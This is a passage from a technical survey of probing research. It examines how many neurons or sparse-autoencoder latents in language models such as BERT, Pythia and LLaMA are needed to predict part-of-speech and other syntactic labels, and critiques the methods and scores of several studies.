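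The problem is less serious in BERT, where the first piece can receive information from the later ones. Antverg and Belinkov averaged the vectors of a word's pieces, as did Pimentel and colleagues. Bondielli and colleagues preferred the first piece, partly because they worried that averaging would dilute the activations that carry the word class. Averaging also changes a sparse code, since a latent that fires on any piece becomes active for the whole word, at a reduced strength.

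A word's last piece also has drawbacks. In a model's later layers, activations increasingly reflect the prediction of the next token. That token belongs to the next word when the probe reads the last piece, but it continues the same word when the probe reads the first piece, so the first piece's activation may contain a prediction of the missing suffix.

Using the same piece of a split word for both probes keeps the comparison fair, but the gap between their scores can still depend on which piece is used. At the first piece, missing information lowers both scores and may make the gap look small. At the last piece, a dense probe may combine the stem, the suffix and the context, while a probe with one or two units has to leave some of that information out. Alternatively, a single latent may respond to the completed word and help the sparse probe more. Researchers do not seem to have measured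 which effect is larger in left-to-right models. Scoring split and unsplit words separately would show how much a result depends on the choice of piece, because an unsplit word is a single token.

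## How many neurons does it take to predict syntactic labels?

The earliest counts predate most of these controls, and they count dimensions of a layer's output. Researchers often called these dimensions neurons before 2023, whereas Gurnee and colleagues counted only the neurons inside MLP layers.

### Counts before 2023

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) studied translation models and language models based on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. In each translation model, the encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 2,000 dimensions. Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear part-of-speech probe on all 2,000 dimensions, ranked them by the probe's weights, and retrained the probe on some of the ranked dimensions. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with a simple lookup for comparison.

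| Input to the tagger | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 dimensions | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Top 400 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 92.8 |
| Top 200 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Bottom 200 | 80.6 | 72.1 | 77.1 |
| Lookup of each word's most frequent tag | 91.6 | 92.8 | 89.3 |

In English and French, the best 400 dimensions did worse than the lookup, so those two scores are no evidence that the selected dimensions encode anything beyond the word's identity. In German, even 200 dimensions beat the lookup. Automatic taggers produced the labels, so the probe also got credit for reproducing their mistakes.

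More detailed labels needed more dimensions. On French tags that also specify features such as tense and person, using only 400 dimensions instead of all of them lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 80.6%, a much larger drop than for plain word classes.

Dalvi and colleagues also compared individual tags by counting the dimensions that made up the top 25% of the probe's total weight for each tag. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, while sentence-final punctuation and English words like "where" took fewer than ten. These counts measure how the probe spread its weight, which depends partly on the penalty used in training, so a sparse probe might need a different number of dimensions for the same tag.

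In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons with which a probe came within half a percentage point of the full probe's accuracy. The size of this set is the $k_\varepsilon$ defined earlier. They joined the outputs of all the layers into one vector and added dimensions in order of rank until the probe reached that accuracy. Besides part-of-speech tags, they used chunking labels, which mark where phrases begin and continue, and CCG supertags, which describe in detail how a word combines with its neighbors.

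| | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions available | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Needed for part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Needed for chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Needed for CCG supertags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

The part-of-speech counts are similar even though BERT and XLNet have more than three times as many dimensions as ELMo. The counts are also sensitive to the margin. With a margin of two points, 250 dimensions were enough for BERT and XLNet and 153 for ELMo, although BERT's result with 250 fell slightly outside the margin on the test set.

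The smaller probes memorized less. Reducing the BERT probe from 9,984 dimensions to 400 hardly changed its accuracy on real tags, but lowered its accuracy on random control tags from about 82% to 64%.

The 400 dimensions are a single set for predicting all 45 part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank. If no two tags shared a dimension, that would be about nine per tag. In BERT, tags did share dimensions, so the count for a single tag could be higher.

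Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, counted separately for each grammatical attribute, such as tense, number or case. They covered 36 languages and used the 768 dimensions of multilingual BERT's final layer. Starting from nothing, they repeatedly added whichever dimension most improved the probe's predictions on held-out data. Choosing 50 dimensions this way would normally mean training about 38,000 probes. They avoided this by fitting a normal distribution to the activations for each value $v$ of the attribute, with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$. For any set of dimensions $C$,

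$$p(v \mid h_C) \propto p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,C})$$

where $\mu_{v,C}$ and $\Sigma_{v,C}$ keep only the entries for the dimensions in $C$. One round of training therefore provides a probe for every possible set.

On average, about 35 dimensions held most of the information that the probe could extract about an attribute, compared with about 10 for fastText's fixed word vectors. Accuracy with 50 dimensions was about the same as with all 768. The full probe may be a weak baseline, though, because it has to estimate almost 300,000 variances and covariances for each value of an attribute. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their information estimates began to fall after a certain number of dimensions. A dense probe that overfitted less might have shown a larger gap between 50 dimensions and all 768. The classifier can also draw curved boundaries, so its counts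 don't apply directly to linear probes.

### Syntactic labels in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of left-to-right language models from the research group EleutherAI. They used seven sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest model has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384.

Of their more than 100 yes-or-no tasks, 67 came from an English treebank with about 281,000 tokens. The paper calls the source the English Web Treebank in one place and the Penn Treebank in another, but the labels are those of Universal Dependencies. The 67 tasks covered 16 part-of-speech tags, 29 dependency relations and 22 labels grouped as morphology, such as past tense and passive voice. The only missing part-of-speech tag was PART, which covers particles such as "not".

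They trained probes for each label in every layer of every model, using adaptive thresholding to discard neurons as $k$ went from 256 down to 1. They recorded the best test F1 across the layers and averaged it over the labels in each group. This gives three curves per model, one each for part of speech, dependency relations and morphology.

The F1 scores behind these curves depend on the share of positive examples chosen for each dataset, which was about 20% in the treebank tasks. A probe that labels every token positive would have an F1 of 0.33 on those tasks. A probe that finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly accepts 5% of the other tokens has an F1 of 0.86 if 20% of tokens are positive, but only 0.41 if 2% are. Most syntactic labels cover well under 20% of ordinary text, so a probe on the same neurons would have a lower F1 there.

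Choosing the best layer by test score also inflates the results somewhat, and more so for the largest model, where there are 32 layers to choose from instead of 6. The averages hide differences between tags. A fairly high average at $k = 1$ could come from near-perfect neurons for punctuation and determiners and poor ones for adjectives.

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the syntactic curves but didn't tabulate the values, so the closest figures are the averages over all kinds of features in the earlier table of selection rules. The baseline for the curves was the random projection described earlier, so they don't show whether the neurons do better than a word lookup. Dalvi and colleagues' 400 English dimensions did not do better than a word lookup.

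### Why did model size make so little difference?

Larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score on programming languages and on facts about people. But for part of speech, the number needed was about the same at every size, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. On some of the simplest text features, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest.

They explain this by two opposing effects. The first follows from the quantization hypothesis, which holds that models learn features in order of how much they improve predictions. Word classes help in almost any sentence, so even a model with 70 million parameters learns them. Someone's occupation matters in far fewer texts, so only larger models have a neuron dedicated to it.

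The opposing effect is neuron splitting, where a larger model can have several narrow neurons in place of a smaller model's single broad one. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capitals, for which a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals in general would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

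This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the curves and did not test it on word classes specifically. A flat average would also result if some tags became sparser as models grew while others split. The word alone is enough to predict most tags, and models of any size have access to it, so the flat curves may reflect how easy the task is more than how models organize grammar.

The setup could also have hidden a modest trend. The initial filter kept 1,024 neurons per layer, which is half of a layer in the smallest model but only one-sixteenth in the largest, so it was more likely to remove useful neurons from large models. Choosing the best layer favors large models instead, and it is hard to say which effect is bigger.

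### The missing dense probe

Gurnee and colleagues report no dense probe for the syntactic labels, either on the residual stream or on a whole layer of neurons. Their curves therefore don't give the gap at $k$. They can provide a lower limit for it, because a well-trained dense probe on the same layer should do at least as well as the probe on 256 neurons:

$$G(k) \ge S_{256} - S_k$$

The true gap could be much larger, because accuracy that has levelled off by $k = 256$ may still improve with many more neurons. On one of the non-syntactic tasks, recognizing false factual statements, accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. Scores with only the first few neurons were quite poor and did not predict this improvement.

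A dense probe on the residual stream might have a further advantage in predicting word classes. Gurnee and colleagues found that a few neurons could not identify prefixes and suffixes well, although a dense probe was fairly accurate. They suggest that the model is unlikely to dedicate neurons to this information because the token embedding already contains it. The residual stream carries the embedding forward, and English suffixes often indicate word class. If a dense probe on the residual stream were much more accurate than a probe on 16 neurons, part of the gap could come from information in the embedding that the MLP layer did not need to recompute.

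So the curves can show how quickly performance improves as a probe gains neurons and whether that differs between model sizes, but not what fraction of the model's linearly readable syntactic information those neurons hold.

### Two neurons that almost match a label

A sparse probe may also need extra neurons because the model and the treebank draw their categories differently. Gurnee and colleagues describe two examples in the largest model. (They used an early release of Pythia, so the neuron numbers may not apply to later ones.)

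Probing for passive verbs turned up neuron 8915 in layer 8. It fires on all of them, so its recall is high. But it also fires on neighboring adpositions, such as "by", and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, so its precision is low. In "the letter was sent by a lawyer hired in May", it should fire on "sent", "by" and "hired". Many linguists would also call "hired" passive, since the phrase means "a lawyer who was hired". The neuron may therefore respond to something like the passive construction, while the treebank label covers only some of its words.

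A search for neurons that respond to verbs found neuron 7566 in layer 9. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, and on little else, so its precision is high. Its recall is low because it does not fire on passive verbs, verbs that act as adjectives, plural verbs at the root of the sentence, or past participles in certain grammatical roles. No single Universal Dependencies label covers exactly the verbs it does fire on.

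A neuron with low precision and a neuron with low recall can have the same F1. Suppose a label applies to 100 tokens. A neuron that fires on all of them and on 100 other tokens has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A neuron that fires on only 50 of them and on no other tokens has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and the same F1.

If the first neuron is too broad, the probe needs a second neuron with a negative weight, perhaps one that fires on adpositions, to cancel the false positives. If it is too narrow, a second neuron with a positive weight must cover the verbs it misses. In both cases, the score jumps between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, even if the first neuron represents a sensible category that differs from the treebank's.

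A neuron can also have high recall and low precision because it responds to several unrelated things. All of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words such as "social security" did this. One has to look at the false positives and judge whether they have anything in common with the label.

Class weighting also affects the balance between precision and recall. Gurnee and colleagues gave the positive and negative classes equal total weight. With 20% positives, one missed positive counted as much in training as four false alarms, which pushes the probe toward high recall.

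The choice of negative examples matters even more. For morphological labels that apply to one word class, such as verb tense, the negatives came only from that class. If this was also true of passive voice, the test contained no adpositions, and only inspecting the neuron's activations could have revealed that it fires on them. Similarly, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The others were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

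## How many SAE latents does it take to predict part of speech?

Bondielli and colleagues' main result is that 498 SAE latents support a good classifier for all 17 part-of-speech tags. They got this number by counting how many latents it takes to respond to most words of each class, which is easier than distinguishing those words from all the others. They also compared a probe on latents with dense probes on two layers of the same model, but they did not score probes at a series of values of $k$. Gurnee and colleagues published curves over $k$ for neurons, but no dense probe.

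### From 131,072 latents to 498

Bondielli and colleagues ran LLaMA-3-8B on GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 tokens from many genres, including news, legal texts and social media. They took the residual stream at layer 30, close to the model's output, and converted it into latents with an SAE from EleutherAI's *sae llama 3 8b 32x* collection. EleutherAI trained the SAEs in this collection, one per layer, on the RedPajama text corpus. All but 826 of the 131,072 latents fired at least once on the treebank.

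The selection then took four steps:

1. For each tag, train a yes-or-no logistic probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty and with extra weight on the rarer answer.
2. Rank the latents that have positive weights in that probe, starting with the largest.
3. Go down the ranking until at least 95% of the training tokens with that tag activate one or more of the latents so far.
4. Merge the 17 resulting groups and train a single classifier on them that chooses among all the tags.

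The third step uses the coverage measure mentioned earlier. Let $T_c$ be the set of tokens with tag $c$, let $L_c^{(k)}$ be the top $k$ latents for that tag, and let $z_j(t)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\left|\{t \in T_c : z_j(t) > 0 \text{ for some } j \in L_c^{(k)}\}\right|}{|T_c|}, \qquad k_c^{\star} = \min\{k : \mathrm{Cov}_c(k) \ge 0.95\}$$

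The table gives the group size $k_c^{\star}$ for each tag. Most of the sizes can be calculated from the paper's appendix, which gives the number of latents with non-zero weights in each probe and the percentage of them that the group contains. Open classes, such as nouns and verbs, gain new words easily, while closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, have few words and rarely change.

| Tag | Kind | Non-zero weights | Latents for 95% coverage |
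|---|---|---|---|
| CCONJ (coordinating conjunction) | closed | 645 | 4 |
| PUNCT (punctuation) | other | 2,129 | 7 |
| PART (particle) | closed | 1,694 | 8 |
| DET (determiner) | closed | 2,647 | 11 |
| NUM (numeral) | closed | 1,001 | 12 |
| ADP (adposition) | closed | 6,511 | 16 |
| SCONJ (subordinating conjunction) | closed | 3,762 | 17 |
| PRON (pronoun) | closed | 2,623 | 20 |
| SYM (symbol) | other | 460 | 26 |
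| AUX (auxiliary) | closed | 2,651 | 28 |
| NOUN | open | 10,043 | 34 |
| INTJ (interjection) | open | 1,010 | 38 |
| VERB | open | 7,404 | 52 |
| PROPN (proper noun) | open | 5,252 | 60 |
| ADV (adverb) | open | 5,218 | 72 |
| ADJ (adjective) | open | 8,877 | 81 |
| X (anything else) | other | 916 | 82 |

Every closed class needs fewer latents than every open class. The group sizes add up to 568, but the merged set has 498 latents because about 12% of them belong to more than one group.

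The noun probe puts non-zero weight on 10,043 latents, but 34 of them are enough to cover 95% of nouns. Bondielli and colleagues did not train a noun probe on those 34 alone, so the F1 of such a probe is unknown. The final classifier can use all 498 latents for every tag, for instance by treating a determiner latent as evidence against a noun. It therefore tests sparsity at $k = 498$ for each tag, not at $k = 34$ for nouns or $k = 16$ for adpositions.

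### The gap to the dense probe

Bondielli and colleagues give these scores for probes on three kinds of input:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Residual stream, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Embedding layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The paper doesn't specify which latents the first row used, but they seem to be the merged set. It describes the SAE probe as using about eight times fewer features than the dense ones, and 4,096 dimensions divided by the merged set's 498 latents is 8.2. A probe on all the active latents would have had about 32 times more features than a dense one. But elsewhere the paper reports different scores for the merged set: an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro F1 of 0.76 with cross-validation, and 0.89 and 0.81 under the heading "train/test".

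The higher pair of scores may have been measured on training data. A per-tag breakdown with the same totals covers 177,410 tokens, which is 70% of the treebank and far too many for an ordinary test split. The cross-validated scores are therefore safer to rely on.

If the row in the comparison used all the latents, replacing the activation with the SAE's code lowered macro F1 by 0.06, and keeping only 498 latents lowered it by another 0.02. Most of the loss would then come from the SAE, and using more latents would recover little of it. If the row used only the 498 latents, the total gap is between 0.06 and 0.08 and can't be divided between the two causes. In either case, the probe on 498 latents scores more than 0.05 below the dense probe in macro F1.

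A few rare tags strongly affect these averages. F1 is 0.96 for punctuation and coordinating conjunctions, 0.94 for determiners and pronouns, and 0.90 for nouns and verbs, but only 0.52 for interjections, 0.49 for symbols and 0.24 for X. Those last three tags make up 1.4% of the tokens, but without them the average would be 0.89 instead of 0.81. The classifier finds most of their tokens but also wrongly gives these tags to about 5,300 others, more than a quarter of its errors. This is typical when training gives rare classes extra weight. Bondielli and colleagues report no per-tag scores for the dense probe, so the gap could be spread evenly over the tags or come mostly from the rare ones.

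Layer 30 may also be a poor layer for the comparison. When Bondielli and colleagues trained their yes-or-no probes on SAEs from other layers, F1 was fairly stable but dipped slightly in the last few layers.

### The same score from the embedding layer

The SAE probe's average score is no better than that of a probe on the embedding layer. The dense probe at layer 30 beats the embedding probe by 4 points of accuracy and 6 points of macro F1. This gain roughly measures how much information the model's layers add beyond the word itself.

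A probe on embeddings can use only the word, or the first piece of a split word. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists "one" 392 times as a numeral, 112 as a noun and 48 as a pronoun in one release of GUM. Unless the tokens themselves differ, for example in capitalization, the probe has to give them all the same tag, so it can be right at most 71% of the time. Tagging the rest correctly requires context, which the residual stream at layer 30 contains.

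Two probes with the same average accuracy may still make different mistakes. The latents may carry enough context to separate the uses of "one" while losing other information about words that the embeddings keep. Scoring only the words that occur with more than one tag would settle this, because the embedding probe has a known ceiling on them. Until someone does that, an accuracy of 0.88 is poor evidence that these latents represent word classes the model inferred from the sentence, because a probe on the embeddings, which come before the first layer, is equally accurate.

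### Random labels and random latents

Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control task with random tags, on which the probe had an accuracy of 0.54 and a macro F1 of 0.42. For the real tags, the paper's text gives 0.88 and 0.97, but its table gives a macro F1 of 0.78. The 0.97 is probably a typo for 0.79, which would match the paper's reported difference of 34 to 37 points between real and random tags.

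They conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role, but the control supports only the narrower conclusion that the probe is not simply a memorized list of words. When tags are random, similar words can get unrelated tags. "Monday" may be a verb and "Tuesday" a conjunction, so the probe has to learn each word separately and cannot guess the tag of a word that never appeared in training. Similar words tend to share the same real tag, so a probe that has learned to tag "Monday" from its embedding will probably tag "Tuesday" correctly too. It can therefore score much higher on real tags than on random ones while relying entirely on the word, and the embedding probe must be doing this.

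It is also unclear whether the control probe used newly selected latents. If it used the 498 selected for the real tags, that selection accounts for part of the 34-point difference.

Another test replaced some of the 498 latents with random ones and trained the classifier again. These are the cross-validated scores:

| Share of the 498 kept | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
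| 25% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The selected latents are clearly better than arbitrary ones, but Bondielli and colleagues don't mention matching the arbitrary latents to the selected ones by firing rate, so the baseline is weak. Always answering "noun" would be right for about 17% of tokens.

The middle rows are more informative. Removing half of the 498 relevant latents lowers accuracy by 18 points, even though the remaining 249 are many more than any one tag's group contains. If the latents were largely copies of one another, the remaining half would have made up for the loss.

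### Coverage does not count false alarms

Unlike the F1 of a k-sparse probe, coverage doesn't reflect false positives, how strongly a latent fires, or whether one latent can cancel another's errors.

The ranking of the noun latents also comes from a probe with 10,043 non-zero weights, so the first 34 may not be the best 34.

The count can therefore be too low or too high. Latents that fire on much of the corpus lower it. A latent that fires on a single rare noun can get a large weight, and each such latent raises the count while adding almost nothing to coverage. An accurate noun probe could thus need more or fewer than the 34 latents counted for nouns.

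Bondielli and colleagues measured the false alarms separately. On the held-out part of GUM, they computed $M_{c,c'}$, the share of tokens with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ is active. A tag's own group nearly always responded: $M_{c,c}$ was 0.92 or higher for every tag except symbols, at 0.89, and X, at 0.73. The coverage found in training therefore carries over to new sentences. To see how far the groups overlap, they defined distinctiveness as

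$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

The average over the 17 tags was 0.27. If every group fired equally often on a given tag, the value would be 1/17, or about 0.06. This baseline is easy to beat because the selection procedure guarantees that a tag's own group fires on about 95% of that tag's tokens but sets no minimum for the other groups.

The denominator of $D(c)$ adds up each group's probability of being active on a token of class $c$, which gives the average number of groups active on such a token. A value of 1 would therefore mean that no other group fires on tokens of class $c$. The paper instead interprets it as meaning that the latents for $c$ fire only on tokens of class $c$. But the determiner group, for example, could have a value of 1 and still fire on every verb in the corpus.

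An average determiner activates about 2.8 of the 17 groups ($M_{c,c}/D(c) = 0.977/0.35$), while an average interjection activates about ten. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that the interjection latents respond to words such as "like" and "well", which GUM tags as interjections only in some contexts.

The test on constructed sentences produced more false positives. It used 160 nouns and 20 verbs in short frames such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk", with optional adjectives, adverbs and punctuation. Average precision was 19%, so about one in five of the groups that fired was correct. Recall was between 0.80 and 0.85 in the "There is" frames and above 0.96 in the others.

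Bondielli and colleagues identified the first-token latents among these false alarms by putting "1." before a sentence that began with "I". The latents that had fired on the pronoun then fired on the numeral instead.

### Do the counts follow the number of word forms?

Bondielli and colleagues interpret the ordering of open and closed classes mainly as a measure of how much the words in each class vary, rather than as a fact about grammar. In their account, a class with a few fixed forms needs only a few latents, one for each form, and no latent has to represent the class as a whole. Their constructed sentences fit this account. When the determiner was always "the", the share of the determiner group that fired never changed. It varied only in frames that alternated between "a", "an" and no article.

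Some closed classes fit the pattern too. Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM* lists 15 word types tagged as particles, several of which are spelling variants of "not" and the possessive ending, and the particle group has 8 latents. It lists 49 pronoun lemmas (dictionary forms), and the pronoun group has 20 latents.

Numerals don't fit so well. Universal Dependencies counts 713 numeral types in a release with 4,274 numeral tokens, and the ten most frequent make up only about 35% of those tokens. Twelve latents that each responded to one numeral would cover less than 40%, far below the 95% that the group of twelve reaches, so at least some of these latents must respond to many different numbers, which all look alike when written in digits. Nouns are another exception. They have the most word types of any class in GUM (6,628 in one release, according to Universal Dependencies) but need fewer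 latents than verbs, proper nouns, adverbs or adjectives.

The results at other layers are harder still to explain by counting forms. Bondielli and colleagues repeated the procedure with the SAEs at layers 2 and 15:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for ADP | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Latents for SCONJ | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Latents for NOUN | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Latents for PROPN | 22 | 47 | 60 |
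| Merged set, all tags | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

They emphasize that the size of the merged set hardly changes. The macro F1 of the classifier trained on it is also similar, at 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81 (the last figure may come from training data). But the counts for individual tags change a great deal. At layer 2, adpositions need almost six times as many latents as nouns, but at layer 30 they need fewer than half as many. The number of prepositions in English does not depend on the layer, so it cannot explain the reversal.

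A more likely cause is that coverage is higher for latents that fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents active on a large share of tokens and tested how well a word's class predicts whether they fire, the reverse of a usual probe. For many such latents in early layers, the AUC was about 0.8 when the class was a broad group of meaningful words. Nouns and proper nouns together were also good predictors, while verbs alone were weaker. If LLaMA's second layer has similar latents, a few of them could cover most nouns and also fire on many verbs and adjectives. That would explain both the small noun group and the low distinctiveness at layer 2, although nobody seems to have checked this in this SAE.

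Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest a more direct way to distinguish grammatical latents from lexical ones. When the words change, a grammatical latent should keep tracking its contrast, whereas a lexical one may disappear. The constructed sentences partly test this by putting many different nouns in the same frame. A full test would also keep the word and change its class, as in "a drink" and "to drink". Bondielli and colleagues found that the noun and verb groups overlap on such pairs, which favors a lexical reading. They found a similar overlap between subordinating conjunctions and prepositions, which share forms such as "after" and "since".

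### The nearest thing to a curve over k

Bondielli and colleagues tested whether the 95% coverage threshold mattered by varying it. A lower threshold gives the classifier smaller groups of latents. Its score rose steadily with the threshold, but using one-third as many latents lowered the score by only about five points. If the larger set was the 498 latents, the smaller one had about 166, or roughly ten per tag. Varying the strength of the L1 penalty made almost no difference.

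That small loss contrasts with the 18 points of accuracy lost when random latents replaced half of the set. Lowering the threshold removes only the lowest-ranked latents in each group, whereas the random replacement presumably removed some of the highest-ranked ones too. Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie in the highest-ranked latents of each group.

The weights also suggest that some groups depend on a single latent more than others. For determiners and for punctuation, one latent has a weight of about 5.5, well above the rest. The largest weight is about 4.3 for coordinating conjunctions and 2.2 for verbs, while for adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns no latent has a weight above 0.8. One latent might be enough for a good determiner probe but quite inadequate for adjectives. This prediction needs testing, because the weights also depend on how strongly each latent fires.

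The threshold sweep gives scores at different sizes, but these do not form the curve of $S_k$, because each step changes the 17 groups by different amounts and the classifier can use the whole merged set for any tag. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested single latents chosen by the same ranking rule, which is the case $k = 1$, but its labels were the first letters of words.

No one seems to have published a curve of $S_k$ on SAE latents for part-of-speech tags. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-latent probes for seven Penn Treebank tags, but only as one of several measures for comparing SAE designs. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) scored individual latents as detectors of word classes in two-layer transformers trained on sentences from a small artificial grammar of English. The best latents of SpaDE, an SAE variant, reached an F1 of 1. Those of standard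 ReLU SAEs and of JumpReLU SAEs, which learn their activation thresholds, scored lower, and for both the sparsity that gave the highest F1 varied by word class. The score at $k = 1$ therefore depends on the SAE as well as the model, even when the grammar is simple and fully known.

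## Do SAE probes beat dense probes on other labels?

Bondielli and colleagues compared an SAE probe with dense probes on one kind of label in one model. Other researchers have compared them on many more labels, most of which describe a whole text, such as its topic or whether it contains a certain phrase. Dense probes usually did at least as well. SAE probes did best when they combined activations from every token in the text, but they lost much of that advantage when dense probes did the same.

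Kantamneni and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons. They argued that nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so a good test of SAEs is whether they help with a practical task. In the terms used here, they looked for conditions in which the gap at $k$ is negative. An SAE loses some information, but a probe limited to a few meaningful latents might overfit less, which could outweigh the loss.

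### The tasks and the probes

Each of the 113 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a text of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The questions include whether a phrase such as "living room" occurs in the text, whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the text. Every probe uses the activation at the text's last token. The main model is Gemma-2-9B, and the SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

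Kantamneni and colleagues chose the latents by difference of means, using $k = 16$ to make the probes easy to interpret and $k = 128$ to get better scores. They used SAEs of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents), which gave six SAE probes per task.

These probes were compared with five methods that use the original activations. Two are logistic regressions, one with a penalty on squared weights (the dense probe) and one on the leading principal components. The other three can learn nonlinear boundaries. They are nearest neighbors, a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The dense probe most often had the highest test score of the five, so it was the main baseline.

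Kantamneni and colleagues first tried many SAEs and values of $k$. On almost every task, AUC kept rising as $k$ went from 1 to 512, usually gradually but on some tasks with a sharp jump at a particular $k$. SAE width made little difference, but SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes, so the main comparison used the least sparse SAE of each width. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they made these choices partly on test scores, which slightly favors the SAE probes. But they chose layer 20 of the model because the competing methods did best there.

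### Does it help to have SAE probes available?

Counting how often an SAE probe wins would not show whether it is useful, because a researcher has to choose a method before seeing the test scores. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated that choice. Let $P$ be the five competing methods and $P'$ the same methods plus the SAE probes. From each set, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, meaning examples held out for making such choices:

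$$p^*(P) = \arg\max_{p \in P}\ \mathrm{AUC}_{val}(p)$$

The benefit of having SAE probes is then the change in test score:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{test}(p^*(P')) - \mathrm{AUC}_{test}(p^*(P))$$

If one of the original five methods has the best validation score, the choice stays the same and $\Delta$ is zero. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test AUC fell slightly.

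Choosing from more methods can lower the test score because validation scores are partly luck. Suppose a dense probe has an AUC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. Picking the SAE probe for its higher validation score lowers the test score by 0.02. Adding six SAE probes at once makes such a mistake more likely, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that this could put SAEs at a disadvantage. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best competing method, the SAE probe also did worse on average.

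They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE with 128,000 latents, and again found no significant advantage for SAE probes. A few tasks favored SAE probes more clearly than any had in Gemma.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

With plenty of clean data, a dense probe has little reason to overfit. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore created three harder conditions:

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison |
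|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Choice by validation score |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Choice by validation score |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Dense probe against one SAE probe with k = 128 |

For label noise, they compared two probes directly because the validation labels were also wrong. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting in any of the three conditions.

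The selection picked SAE probes on as many as 40 tasks in some settings, so this was not because the selection ignored them. With very few examples, though, many methods had a perfect validation score and the tie-breaking rule favored SAE probes, so being picked in those cases was no sign of quality.

The two lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, had earlier reported the opposite, concluding in a blog post that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's methods. They compared SAE probes with dense methods on more than 60 tasks. SAE probes won 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of tasks, and at higher noise levels they won on more than 60%.

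A note at the top of the post now describes the later results as "substantially more negative". Part of the change comes from asking a different question. Winning 27% of comparisons helps only if a researcher can tell in advance which ones the SAE probes will win, and according to the post, these probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there was little data.

The label-noise result is harder to reconcile, because both versions compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The probe in the post had a penalty on squared weights and used 100 latents from the SAE with 1 million. The probe in the paper had an L1 penalty and used 128 latents from the SAE with about 16,000. The paper also included more tasks, and any of these changes could have contributed to the different result. In a second post, Subhash and Josh write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at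 first, but the improvement disappeared when they worked hard on the competing method.

### What the chosen latents respond to

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the probes on data that differed from the training data. They changed the test texts for eight tasks, for instance by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The dense probe generally performed better than the SAE probe on the changed texts.

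One latent explains what went wrong on the "living room" task. Its test AUC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested it on translations of the phrase into 15 languages, it was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

They also tested whether irrelevant latents in the probe caused the drop in AUC. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, using short descriptions of what each responds to, and then dropped the less relevant ones. Going from eight latents to one raised AUC on the French texts by only 0.024, much less than the fall from 0.99 to 0.64, so the main problem was the "living room" latent itself. A latent described as responding to scientific equipment had a slightly higher AUC on the French texts, at 0.65.

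The same could happen with a word class. If a sparse determiner probe relies on latents for "the" and "a", it will fail on French even if the model represents determiners the same way in both languages. We would learn more from that failure about the selected latents than about the model.

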